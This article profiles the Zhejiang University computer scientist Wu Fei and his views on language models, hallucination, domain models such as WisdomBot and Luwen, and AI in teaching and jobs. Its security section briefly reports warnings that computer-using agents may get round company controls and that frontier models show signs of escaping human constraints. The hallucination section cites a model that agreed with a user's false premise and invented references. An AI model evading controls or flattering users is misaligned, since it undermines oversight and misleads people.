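# Wu Fei on large language models, generative AI and their risks

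## Who Wu Fei is and where he has spoken about AI

Wu Fei (吴飞) is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China. He is dean of the university's undergraduate school, leads a research team that builds language models for teaching, law and scientific computing, and has written textbooks that many Chinese students use to learn artificial intelligence (AI). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has commented publicly on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. He has also written and spoken more broadly about generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code.

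His name is common. A communication scholar at the same university and a philosopher at Peking University are also named 吴飞, so a quotation under that name needs an affiliation before it can be credited to the computer scientist.

### Posts, teaching and books

Zhejiang University's *Prof. WU Fei* (2022), published two months before ChatGPT appeared, describes Wu Fei as director of the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, with a career of twenty years. The occasion was a teaching prize worth one million yuan, the highest the university awards. Ji Yuya reported in *Zhejiang Daily* on 11 June 2025 that Wu had been director since at least December 2019 and was dean of the undergraduate school (纪, 2025). He also sits on the national panel that reviews degree programmes in intelligent science and technology.

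Much of his teaching is labelled "AI+X", where X is any other subject. In April 2021 he and colleagues from six universities started a programme with the companies Huawei, Baidu and SenseTime to teach the basics of AI to students outside computer science. A year later it had only 66 graduates. One of Wu's doctoral students took the programme. He had first written to Wu in December 2019, as a second-year chemistry student, to ask how to use AI to make drugs. Wu at first refused to take him as a doctoral student because, he told 纪, AI is hard to enter at that level without an undergraduate grounding, and he had only one place a year. He changed his mind after seeing the student's research and the AI courses he had taken, and the student became his first doctoral student in AI with a first degree outside computing.

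Wu's textbook *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence: Models and Algorithms* came out in autumn 2019 and later won a first prize in the national textbook awards. In 2019 he also completed a high school information technology textbook, which more than ten provinces and municipalities had adopted by 2022. His audio introduction to AI for schoolchildren had over 100,000 plays on the podcast platform Ximalaya by 2022.

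His popular book 走进人工智能 (Entering Artificial Intelligence), from Higher Education Press, is for adults with no technical training. It covers AI's history, its techniques, its use in research across disciplines, and training people to innovate with it. It mixes the technical material with human history and stories about individuals. Its motto is to know what AI means, understand how it works, keep to its rules, and put it into practice; the third of these relates to risk.

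### How a language model learns

A language model treats text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. 四川大学图书馆 (2025), the library of Sichuan University, explains it to students in roughly this way: the model produces an answer by predicting how likely one word is to appear after another. That is a simplification, since the calculation takes in the preceding text as well as the last word. The probability of a whole passage is then a product:

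P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ is the second, and the upright bar means "given". The left-hand side is a joint probability, which 张, 杨 and 徐 (2023) use to distinguish two families of model in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, a review from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A discriminative model estimates the probability of a category given some data, as a spam filter does with an email. A generative model estimates the joint distribution, which it can use to produce new examples.

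Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often many billions of them) that determine its probabilities. If the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Zhejiang is Hangzhou", the model is given the first five words and has to predict the sixth. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct word. If it gave "Hangzhou" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process with more text. Developers can train on so much text because the next word is already in it, so nobody has to label anything.

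This first stage, called pre-training, produces a program that continues text. Given one line of an exam paper, it may write the next line instead of answering the question. The Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin describes ChatGPT's training as pre-training followed by supervised fine-tuning and then a reward model. For the fine-tuning, people write good responses to sample requests, and developers train the model further on those pairs, which is instruction tuning in the strict sense. For the reward model, people rank several responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score, then adjusts the first model towards responses that the second one rates highly.

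张 and colleagues count this use of human feedback among three key techniques behind ChatGPT, along with pre-training and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the request without its parameters changing. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code.

Pre-training is "data-driven" because the system's abilities come from patterns in examples, and nobody writes down the rules of grammar or a list of capitals. For decades, most AI researchers instead wrote rules by hand. Wu sums up the field's seventy years as "two falls, three rises" in a *Zhejiang Daily* article by the reporter Xie Danying (谢, 2026). He said the technology sank whenever it failed to solve real problems and quickly rose again when researchers found a new approach.

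The reporter supplied the details of the first fall. Early programs depended on hand-written rules that could never be complete because the real world was too complicated, and funders left in the 1970s. The second rise came in the 1980s with expert systems, which stored the knowledge of specialists, such as doctors, in a form that a program could apply. Wu himself said these systems were brittle, hard to maintain and unable to deal with cases outside their rules.

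Suppose a diagnostic program contains the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". The rule does not cover a patient with a stiff neck and no fever, so somebody has to write another rule, check it against all the existing ones, and repeat the process for the next odd case. A data-driven system uses thousands of past records with their diagnoses to learn how much weight each symptom should carry. It can then give some answer for a combination that nobody foresaw, though there is no written rule to consult if the answer looks wrong. 谢 dates the turn towards learning from data to the 2000s, with the image-recognition program AlexNet as the public proof in 2012. Large language models belong to the third rise.

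### The research team

Wu's team has not entirely given up the older idea. It calls itself the cross-media model collaborative computing team, and on its page at 浙江大学 (Zhejiang University) it traces its origins to a group that Pan Yunhe and Zhuang Yueting built up from about 2000. The team describes its central problem there as "data-driven, knowledge-guided and model collaboration". "Data-driven" refers to the approach just described. "Knowledge-guided" probably means that existing human knowledge should guide what a system learns, though the page does not define it.

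Model collaboration covers building, training and running different models that share a task, including dividing the work between large computers in the cloud and small devices such as phones. A phone might, for instance, handle easy requests itself and send hard ones to the cloud.

The group turned to generative AI fairly recently. Its prizes from 2021 and 2022 were for platforms for graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as which customers buy which goods. The two research prizes from 2024 were for a system to support the courts and a platform on which models cooperate in specialised fields. The team now concentrates on generative models for education, law and scientific computing. Part of that work contributes to the Zhihai series, the university's family of domain models (language models adapted to one field). Peking University's *Zhejiang University’s “Zhihai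 Series” LLMs for AI-powered Courses in Vertical Domains* dates the series to a research consortium of August 2023.

The membership extends beyond computer science. Wu Yiquan works in the law school. Wang Yongwei, in the college of media, studies how to detect AI-generated content and helped build a public checking service with the provincial broadcaster. The team reports that the service has been used more than a million times. Chen Jingyuan works on AI in education and co-wrote two of the texts below with Wu Fei.

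### Public statements since ChatGPT

The public learns Wu's views from three kinds of sources, which deserve different degrees of trust. He approved every word of the texts he signed. Newspaper quotations are his words, but a reporter chose them. Statements from his university or team may contain none of his own words or ideas.

- 2025, *Frontiers of Digital Education*, volume 2, issue 2. A signed editorial on generative AI and higher education. Wu and Chen (2025), in *Collaboration of Generative AI and Human*, place AI beside the steam engine, electricity, computers and the internet as a general-purpose technology.
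- 2025, the same journal. "DeepSeek: Toward Global Education Empowerment for a Whole society", which Frontiers of Digital Education lists under Wu's name alone. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models are open-weight: anyone can download, run and adapt them.
- 2025, the same journal. A research paper with Dong Zhiang and Chen on using language models for cognitive diagnosis, the estimation of what a student has and has not mastered. This is technical work more than public comment.
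- By June 2025, Higher Education Press. The book 走进人工智能, signed by Wu.
- 11 June 2025, *Zhejiang Daily*. Quotations in 纪's feature on the university's new compulsory AI course. The subject is why every student should learn about AI, and his short answer is that a university should teach what society needs.
- 13 May 2026, *Zhejiang Daily*. Quotations in 谢's article, which opened a series on the AI boom. Wu speaks about the history of AI, about American companies' focus on closed models and China's lead in open ones, and about two routes by which AI enters an industry: AI specialists move into it, or its own experts take up AI tools.

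The list is incomplete. It includes no television interviews or conference talks, and its late start does not mean that Wu was silent in 2023 and 2024.

Both newspaper articles appeared in the official paper of his home province, and neither quotes anyone who disagrees with him. His remarks are short and the text around them is not his, so it is easy to credit him with points he didn't make. In the 2026 article, for example, the reporter, not Wu, discusses the "jagged" intelligence of models that win gold at the mathematics olympiad but cannot read an analog clock.

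Wu builds models for education and law, so unlike most commentators he knows first-hand what it takes to make a general model useful in one field. He also has a stake in the conclusion that such models are worth building. He has a similar stake in what his signed work on education argues. Chen, his co-author on the editorial, is on his team and helps run the university's general AI teaching, and the journal's publisher, Higher Education Press, also publishes Wu's best-known textbook and his popular book. Wu is therefore recommending work he is part of, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

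Wu Fei's position as dean probably has the strongest influence on what he says about teaching. *新增3个前沿专业、招生大类内专业任选……浙江大学发布2026年本科招生培养亮点* (吴 and 周, 2026), a Hangzhou news report from June 2026 by Wu Yuexi and Zhou Yiying, lists compulsory general AI courses at five levels and more than 220 courses that combine AI with another field. The report does not name Wu Fei, and its promotional claims are the university's. But the courses are for undergraduates and he heads the undergraduate school, so when he argues that every student should study AI, he is defending a policy he administers. His job also gives him information that an outside critic would not have. He told 纪 that before the compulsory course began, at least a dozen or so of the university's colleges had telephoned to ask for computer scientists to teach AI to their students. That is decent evidence of demand within the university, though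 it does not show that the course works.

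## What language models can do, why they err and how to make them trustworthy

In December 2024 Wu, Shen and colleagues published *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models*, a long review of what large models can do and where they fall short. They briefly credit the best models of the day, such as OpenAI's o1, with human-like understanding, generation and reasoning. They then describe the problems with using such models in specialised fields. The models may give outdated or made-up information, their decisions are hard to explain, and they are expensive to run. Adding new knowledge often requires expensive retraining.

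The review has twenty authors, so Wu may not have written every sentence. But he is its first author, and its main remedies (outside knowledge and cooperation between models) match his team's motto.

### Why models make things up

Hallucination is output that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported. Wu, Shen and colleagues trace it to how a model stores knowledge. Training on huge amounts of text leaves facts implicit in the parameters, with no separate entries to look up, date or correct.

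An invented example shows how this produces errors. A model has to complete the sentence "AlphaGo first beat a professional Go player in ...". The right answer is 2015, when Google DeepMind's program beat the European champion Fan Hui, but far more people wrote about its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Suppose that similar sentences in the training text continue with "2016" in 55% of cases, "2015" in 30%, "2017" in 10% and "2014" in 5%. A well-trained model will give the four words those same probabilities, so its most likely answer, "2016", is wrong.

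More training on the same text would not help. The average training penalty with these probabilities is about 1.07. A model that gave the correct year the highest probability, with 0.90 on "2015", 0.06 on "2016", 0.03 on "2017" and 0.01 on "2014", would have an average penalty of about 2.16, so training would push it back towards the error. Once the model has written "2016", it also predicts the following words from that year. It may then mention Seoul and Lee Sedol. These details are correct for a different match, and they make the mistake look well supported.

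The probabilities are made up, but a real model has made this mistake. In *WisdomBot*, a paper on a teaching model with Wu as last author, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked their model almost the same question, and it answered March 2016. When they let it use a search engine, it answered October 2015 and named Fan Hui.

*WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report co-authored by Wu Fei on the group's legal model, gives the training objective as a formula. The formula has no term for truth, so the model can only be as accurate as its training text allows. Later fine-tuning can correct particular mistakes, but only if someone notices them.

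If Wu's explanation is right, models should handle facts they are given better than facts they have to recall. A September 2025 comparison, *警惕 AI“信口开河”* (roughly, "Beware of AI's Loose Talk"), is relevant here. Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 Chinese and American models at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) and scored factual accuracy and faithfulness separately, each out of 100.

Some factual questions were requests for information. When asked for three references on consumer privacy, one model invented all three papers. Other factual questions contained a trap. In one, a user complained about an iPhone bought in 2000, seven years before the first iPhone went on sale, and one model agreed that it had been a poor phone and recommended the "iPhone 2" of 2001. The faithfulness questions required no outside knowledge. For example, a model had to write a short text using the character for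 "tree" exactly three times, or judge a statement using only a supplied article.

All 37 models scored lower on facts than on faithfulness. GPT-5 in thinking mode came first overall, with 72 for facts and 100 for faithfulness. Claude 4 Opus in thinking mode had the best factual score, 73. DeepSeek's R1 scored 52 for facts and 68 for faithfulness. The gap between the two scores fits Wu's explanation, although the faithfulness questions may have been easier. Every faithfulness score is a multiple of four, which suggests that there were only 25 of these questions.

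Jiang and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, control hallucination comparatively well. Their table only partly supports this. Thinking mode raised Claude 4 Opus's factual score from 64 to 73 but lowered Grok 3's from 36 to 29. The ranking is a poor guide to the models of late 2026 because the tests were in Chinese, according to HKU's announcement, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

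### What data alone does not supply

The texts Wu signed differ somewhat on whether models can reason. A month after the review credited models with human-like reasoning, Chen and colleagues wrote that general models lacked the capacity to analyze, evaluate and innovate. They relied on two works from 2023. In one, researchers found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 struggled with logic problems on unfamiliar data. In the other, the authors argued that such models respond only from patterns in their training data, which limits their originality. Both works predate o1, which may explain much of the disagreement.

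Doubts about AI's originality lasted longer at the university. Zhejiang University's *Does AI outperform teachers, or is it the other way around?* (January 2026), which does not quote Wu, reports that a team teaching medical AI thought AI was good at recombining and summarising but poor at going beyond existing patterns.

Nine months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. It also released a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The result shows that these systems can reason and find new things.

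Wu's review has held up better on this point. Wu, Shen and colleagues expected the next generation of AI to produce new hypotheses and discoveries in fields including mathematics. They expected this from models that cooperate and draw on structured expert knowledge. The proof supports their forecast but doesn't show that this approach was necessary. It also does little to solve hallucination, because a program can check every step of a formal proof but can't certify a diagnosis or legal advice in the same way.

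The review makes a narrower claim about causation. The co-authors call causal reasoning vital for embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine, but they do not explain why. The usual argument is that records show which things occur together, while a robot has to predict the effects of its actions. For example, a warning light may come on whenever a machine breaks down, but removing the bulb does not repair the machine.

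Physical laws are another thing that people can supply directly. Wu, Shen and colleagues discuss physics-informed neural networks, in which the training penalty has two parts:

penalty = error on the measurements + λ × violation of the physical law

The number λ sets how much weight the law gets. If the network predicts temperatures along a metal bar, for example, the second part grows when the predictions violate the heat equation. Such networks need less data and handle noise better, but they train slowly, sometimes fail to converge, and perform badly on problems with many dimensions.

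### Documents, expert knowledge and human checking

Retrieval changes the model's input but not its parameters. In the invented example, adding an article about Fan Hui to the request might raise the probability of "2015" from 0.30 to 0.92, leaving 0.08 for the other three years combined. Wu, Liu and colleagues compare this to turning a closed-book exam into an open-book one.

Their legal model has six libraries: laws, document templates, textbooks, cases, past questions from the legal qualification exam, and common legal questions with answers. When somebody asks a question, the software uses keywords to decide which libraries to search. It looks for entries that share words with the question, then for entries whose similarity in meaning reaches a set threshold. The model receives these entries along with the question. If a law changes, the team can update the library without retraining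 the model.

On 30 factual questions, WisdomBot scored 35% from memory and 93% with a search engine. (Since 35% of 30 is ten and a half, the markers presumably gave half marks.) The test was small, and its questions suited a search engine. Retrieval also fails if the search finds the wrong document or the model misreads the right one. Wu, Liu and colleagues admit to both weaknesses, calling their own matching inadequate and saying the model has trouble combining what it finds.

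Developers can also use training to put expert knowledge into a model's parameters. Some hide important names in the training text more often than ordinary words, so that the model is trained more often to predict them. Others turn a knowledge graph, a store of facts about how things are related, into sentences and fine-tune the model on those. But Wu, Shen and colleagues cite research in which too many unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data made a model overfit, so that it did worse on other areas of knowledge.

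A human checker reduces the number of errors that reach the reader but does not make the model more accurate, because checking changes neither the request nor the parameters. If a model errs in 10% of its answers and the checker catches four errors in five, 2% of the answers that reach the reader are wrong. The checker needs to know the subject, because hallucinations are fluent. Instructors who built a programming assistant for Zhejiang University's mathematics department found that some of its answers sounded convincing but failed under logical scrutiny. In the review, Wu and his co-authors discuss an automated version of this check, in which one AI agent solves a mathematical problem and another verifies the result.

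### Domain models and the Zhihai series

Wu's group has pursued domain models furthest as a remedy. These models combine specialist training with retrieval from a specialist library. Cost is one reason to use them. Wu, Shen and colleagues want large general models to work with small specialised ones. The large model might plan a job and hand parts of it to the small ones, which respond faster and offer better privacy.

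Peking University lists four released models in the Zhihai series: Sanle for AI education, Luwen for judicial affairs, Jinpan for finance and Dayu for accounting. Work had also begun on models for other subjects, including drug synthesis, geography, film production and the study of Dunhuang. Luwen is the best documented of the released models. Wu's team reports on a Zhejiang University page that Luwen has been used more than 130,000 times.

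WisdomBot is probably the English name of Sanle, though Chen and colleagues never use the name Sanle. Both are for teaching AI and come from Zhejiang University, and Luwen's English name, WisdomInterrogatory, also begins with "Wisdom".

To train WisdomBot, the team picked 117 broad concepts out of AI textbooks by hand. They then had ChatGPT play a student and ask questions about each one, which gave them 981 finer concepts and 1,196 questions after cleaning. They put these into 39 templates based on Bloom's Taxonomy, a scheme from education research that ranks mental tasks from remembering up to creating. ChatGPT screened the resulting instructions, and human experts wrote the answers with GPT's help. The team used the final 38,784 pairs of instructions and answers to fine-tune existing Chinese models.

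Ten AI experts, and separately GPT-4, compared WisdomBot with the Chinese-Alpaca models on the team's own questions. WisdomBot won at least 63% of the time in every category. On the validation questions from C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam covering 52 subjects, WisdomBot averaged 62.06, compared with 59.37 for Qwen-7B-Chat, one of the models it was built on. Its average in science and technology rose from 51.61 to 59.17, but its score in high school Chinese fell from 78.95 to 57.89, apparently from 15 right answers out of 19 to 11.

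The training made a small model better at the subject it was meant to teach, but somewhat worse elsewhere. The paper does not compare WisdomBot with the strongest general models of January 2025, so it cannot show that a school would do better with WisdomBot than with one of those. The method is also somewhat circular, because a language model supplied much of the "expert" material, helped to write the answers and then judged some of the results. Experts checked the work, but any of ChatGPT's errors that they missed went into WisdomBot.

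The evidence for Luwen has a similar gap. Wu, Liu and colleagues built it by further training Baichuan, a Chinese model, on 200 gigabytes of text, a fifth of it legal, and then fine-tuning it on 100,000 instruction pairs. On 50 questions about which laws apply to a situation, human judges gave Luwen 84.0 and GPT-3.5 38.0. On the judicial exam, Luwen got 18% right and GPT-3.5 got 22%. Their report is from April 2026, but the version of GPT-3.5 they used dates from June 2023, so even beating it on every test would have shown little about how Luwen compares with current general models.

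Specialist data is the main constraint on this approach. Researchers using WisdomBot for teaching told Zhejiang University that the biggest barrier was a lack of high-quality datasets for each field, not the model's capability. Such datasets are hard to build because, under the group's methods, someone who knows the subject has to turn textbooks or court judgments into questions and answers, or check a machine's attempt. Material also goes out of date. When China's Civil Code came into force, the Luwen team had to build a dictionary to replace old legal terms in its training data.

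Much of the existing data stays inside the institutions that produced it. Xie (2026) describes hospitals that do not even accept one another's test results. Researchers from Alibaba's DAMO Academy had to install separate servers at every partner hospital to develop a cancer-screening system.

### Security, responsible development and human control

Federated learning lets institutions get round this by training a model together without sharing their records. For example, each hospital can train a copy of the model on its own patients' records and send back only the changes to the parameters. Wu, Shen and colleagues discuss security and privacy mainly in this setting.

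The first danger they describe is leakage. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the original data from the parameter changes, or use the finished model to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Developers can add random noise to hide individuals, a method called differential privacy, but too much noise makes the model worse. The second danger is poisoning, in which a participant sends changes meant to damage the shared model. Software can look for contributions that differ from the rest, but honest contributions can differ too. A children's hospital, for example, will send unusual changes because it has unusual patients.

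These are specific engineering problems, and the review treats them that way. Its co-authors mention the European Union's data protection law as a constraint on developers, but they propose no new rules for regulators in their discussion of security. Elsewhere they ask developers more generally for AI that is responsible, transparent and reliable, especially in sensitive fields. These qualities cover a good part of what policy documents call trustworthy AI, which is reliable, explainable, fair, secure and accountable. The co-authors do not set a standard that a model would have to meet before release.

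The challenges they list are differences between tasks, between models and between datasets, together with security and privacy. They do not list loss of human control, though they mention a training method that provokes harmful outputs from a model in order to remove them. In Xie's article of May 2026, Jiang Tianyi of the internet company NetEase warns that agents able to operate a computer have too much power and too many permissions, and may get round a company's controls. Wu does not comment on this warning in the article.

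Six months later *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the subject. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also raises the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Neither the 2024 review's list of challenges nor Wu's remarks to Xie address that possibility.

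## Teaching, learning and jobs

Wu argues most directly for generative AI when writing about education, in the 2025 editorial with Chen Jingyuan and in his commentary on DeepSeek from the same journal issue.

### The case for AI in the classroom

Wu and Chen call AI a general-purpose technology and argue that it upsets teaching centred on accumulating and passing on knowledge, especially now that generative AI can create new content and solutions as people do. This is a generous view of the models, given that the WisdomBot paper, which both co-authored in January of the same year, described general models as lacking the capacity to innovate.

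They also argue that writing prompts is creative work because students have to imagine possibilities, explore concepts and anticipate the response, all skills that schools already want to teach. This is plausible for some prompts. A student who asks a model to argue against her essay from the standpoint of a particular historian has to think about the essay, the historian and the likely objections, but a student who pastes in an assignment question doesn't have to do any of this. The editorial has no evidence on which kind of prompt students usually write.

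Their main claim is that people and generative AI working together "can achieve better learning outcomes than either one working alone". In their view, older technology merely added to human effort, while people and generative AI are supposed to improve each other. They cite no study for their main claim, and the ten articles in the issue, as they describe them, include new models, a mathematics benchmark, surveys and commentary, but no controlled trial of learning. In the closing sentence, they call for ethical consideration and more research on technical, pedagogical and societal challenges, but they don't say what those challenges are.

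In his commentary *DeepSeek*, Wu (2025) is more enthusiastic still. He expects DeepSeek's models to identify each student's strengths and weaknesses so that teachers can adapt their material. Students who are stuck would get more time and practice, while those who have mastered the topic would move on. The models would also help university teachers prepare quizzes, plan courses and write teaching materials, leaving more time for creative work with students.

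A downloaded language model doesn't do the first of these by itself. It has no record of what a student got wrong last week, so somebody has to build a system that collects the student's answers, estimates what the student knows and passes the estimate to the model. Wu knows this, since he co-wrote a technical paper on that kind of estimate in the same issue.

Wu also bases his argument on access. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and he expects thousands of developers who review each other's work to make faster progress than a company with a closed model. A school with little money does gain something from open weights, though it still needs computers to run the model or a company to run it for them. The point about mutual review fits ordinary open-source software better than an open-weight model, because nobody can read and correct billions of parameters the way a programmer corrects a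 line of code. Developers can still fine-tune the model or build software around it.

The commentary does not discuss errors or misuse. Errors matter for his proposal because a teacher who saves an hour by generating a quiz has to spend some of it checking the answers. DeepSeek's R1 was weak on facts in the Hong Kong comparison later that year.

### Do students learn more with AI?

The claim that a pair beats either partner alone is a strong one. Suppose that a student scores 60 on a task, an AI system scores 90, and the two together score 80. The AI has helped the student, but the pair has done worse than the AI would have done alone. For the pair to beat both, it needs

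score of the pair > the higher of the two separate scores

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared humans working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. On average, the pairs did better than the humans alone but worse than whichever partner was better. They fell short of the better partner on decisions and did relatively well at creating content, which is closer to what Wu and Chen have in mind. Pairs also tended to do better when the human was the stronger partner, presumably because a person who knows the subject can tell when to overrule the machine. Students often don't know the subject well enough to do that. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved a modern chatbot.

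However, a student can score well on a task without learning much from it. Schools care about what students can do later, and often about what they can do without help. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured both task performance and learning in a randomised mathematics experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some pupils practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chat program running GPT-4. The rest had a tutoring version of the same model, which was given instructions from teachers and offered hints instead of full answers. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI.

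During practice, the pupils with the plain program scored 48% higher than those without AI, and the pupils with the tutoring version 127% higher. In the exam, the pupils who had used the plain program scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but its users did only about as well in the exam as the pupils without AI.

So pupils did do better with the program than alone, but only while they had it. Many seem to have used the plain program as a crutch. GPT-4's successors make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that doesn't obviously help, because a program that is always right gives a pupil even less reason to work through the problem.

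*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from a trial at Harvard. Each of 194 physics students took one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around active exercises, with the order varied between groups. They learned more from the tutor, and in less time. The instructors had designed the tutor carefully and given it worked solutions, so this is good evidence for a well-made tutor. The trial covered only two lessons, though, and did not test whether a teacher and an AI together work better than either alone.

 

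### What happened in Zhejiang University's classrooms

Zhejiang University has an assistant that runs on WisdomBot and answers students with questions such as "Why?" and "What if…?" so that they reach their own conclusions. The university described it in January 2026, when it published a book of classroom cases. The design is encouraging because it resembles the tutoring version in the Turkish trial, but the university's account includes no test results.

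Most of the successes in that account concern speed or use. In a course on automatic control theory with about 110 students, many said they understood the theory in class but could not apply it to problems. Generative AI now writes simulation code for them and animates the equations. ChatMate, a mathematics platform, gained more than 10,000 subscribers within a year. These numbers show that students want the help, but they don't measure how much students learn from it. The university has funded 212 teaching research projects since 2024, and some of them aim to measure the effect on learning.

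Zhejiang University is fairly open about the failures. When the mathematics department's programming assistant gave convincing but illogical answers, instructors used them in class to show students what hallucination looks like. This is a sensible use of the mistakes, provided someone in the class can spot them. In another course, a student compared an AI's comments on a paper with those of the student's adviser. The AI 
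covered structure, grammar and formatting thoroughly, while the adviser asked whether the main argument held up and then debated it with the student.

The university chose these cases for a book promoting its own programme, and the account does not quote Wu. The cases fit his view that teachers remain irreplaceable better than they fit his claim about learning outcomes.

### The compulsory course

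Wu's response to the spread of AI is to teach every student about it. "We teach whatever society needs," he told 纪, adding that the university could not leave its own students with no way to learn about AI when everyone outside was talking about it. Students elsewhere seem to lack such teaching. The People's Daily Online (2026) commentary *当AI成为“标配”，大学该教什么* (roughly, "What Should Universities Teach When AI Is Standard?") cites a survey of 1,953 undergraduates at more than 400 Chinese universities. Over 99% used AI tools, but fewer than 30% said their university offered systematic courses on AI, and more than 60% were unsure of the reasonable limits on its use.

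Zhejiang University made its AI Fundamentals course compulsory for undergraduates who entered in 2024. In spring 2025, nearly 3,000 students took it in 58 classes. The 67 teachers came from 29 colleges, and only a handful were from computer science. Gong, Chen and Ye (2025) describe the course's three versions in detail in *Designing AI Literacy Curriculum for Multidisciplinary Undergraduates*. The Chen cited here is Wu's colleague Chen Jingyuan.

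| Version | Main students | Required beforehand | What students should be able to do | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Science, engineering, agriculture, medicine | Python or C, and basic computer science | Read, change and run AI code | 67.5% exam, 32.5% project, up to 20% bonus |
| B | Social sciences | Python | Use AI for text analysis and social simulation | 60% exam, 30% assignment or project, 10% talk |
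| C | Humanities and arts | Nothing | Understand the main ideas and choose suitable tools | 40% exam, 30% assignments, 30% project |

Students can choose a harder version of the course than the one for their subject. For instance, a first-year student of Japanese switched from version C to version B because he wanted some programming.

Using teachers from other fields solved a shortage of computer scientists but also created work. Mao Ruohan, who studied archaeology and museums from his first degree to his doctorate, told 纪 that he needed at least five or six hours to prepare each 90-minute class. The head of version C used him to test the shared textbook and slides, reasoning that if Mao could teach from them, they were ready. For version B's textbook, social science students were asked to circle whatever they could not follow. Wu sat in on a class in which an environmental scientist explained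 machine learning by comparing its stages with shopping for food and cooking it.

Between September and December 2024, the course team surveyed 901 randomly chosen first-year students. About 86% had not studied AI before, and about 95% thought it necessary to study it. More than 70% of students in science and information subjects wanted technical skills such as programming, while more than 80% of those in the humanities and in medicine hoped that AI would help their careers.

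It is harder to say whether the course works. Gong and colleagues surveyed 246 students from a pilot term, and over 70% found it beneficial. But the students were judging their own progress and had chosen to take the course, and some of the researchers had helped to design or run it. Testing students before and after the course, ideally with a comparison group, would give more convincing evidence. The researchers also learned from interviews that many students misjudged their level and lost time switching courses.

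Timing is also a problem for Wu's principle. *就业市场“上新”快，高校如何才能跟得上* (roughly, "New Jobs Appear Fast: How Can Universities Keep Up?"; 纪 and Zhao Lujie, 2026) quotes an administrator at Shaoxing University who calculates that a new degree takes about two years to approve and four more to produce its first graduates. By then, employers may want something else. A design teacher at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University had the same problem within one term. When his elective on generative AI began in spring 2024, the tools could only turn text into images, but by the end of term they could make videos.

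One advantage of Wu's approach is that a general course can be changed faster than a degree. But the three versions will probably not last equally well. Much of version A's time goes to topics such as regression, search and neural networks, which change slowly. Half of version C's hours go to using current tools, studying applications and doing a project, and some of that material will date quickly.

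### AI literacy and ethics

The course follows a "red book" on AI literacy that Zhejiang University published in 2024. Gong and colleagues summarise its definition of AI literacy as the ability to understand AI, use it, innovate with it and engage with it ethically.

The ethical part has five items. Students should be aware of data security and privacy, and watch for algorithmic bias and for what the English summary calls "model illusion", almost certainly hallucination. They should want AI to do good and to serve people. The last two items, which are broader, are that humans and machines should live together and that people should keep adding to human knowledge and share it universally. A teacher would probably find it much harder to assess a student's belief in human-machine symbiosis than to set an exam question on privacy or bias.

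Another item in the red book, listed under innovation, is that students should be able to reflect without relying on intelligent tools. This item is probably more useful for learning. The pupils in Turkey lost something close to this ability when they practised with the plain chat program, and a teacher can test for it by taking the tools away.

Ethics has a smaller place in the courses than in the definition. None of the learning objectives that Gong and colleagues list for versions A, B and C mentions it, although individual classes may cover it. Wu had earlier led a group of 40 teachers from 15 universities that designed a national introduction to AI for computing students. Chen Jingyuan (2023), in the slides *人工智能及其交叉人才培养* (roughly, "AI and Interdisciplinary Talent Training"), lists ethical awareness as one of that course's four aims. Yet ethics and safety take up 3 of its 61 teaching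 hours, about 5%, compared with 7 for reinforcement learning. The three hours cover trustworthy AI, explainability, and attacks on algorithms and defences against them.

The students don't seem to be asking for more ethics teaching. In the pilot survey, most wanted technical skills and ways to apply them in their own subjects, and fewer than half were interested in social participation or innovative thinking. If a university taught only what its students demanded, ethics would probably take up even less of the curriculum. "What society needs" is a better standard in this respect, but someone still has to decide what that is, and employers are likely to push harder for programmers than anyone does for ethics.

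### Jobs

In these texts and interviews, the only work Wu says he expects AI to change is the routine work of teachers. Through the course, he implicitly advises graduates of any subject to learn some AI. He also told 纪 that he expected the course to create new demand for AI teaching from various disciplines.

The evidence on young workers is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it saw no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. Both results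 are compatible with employers keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners.

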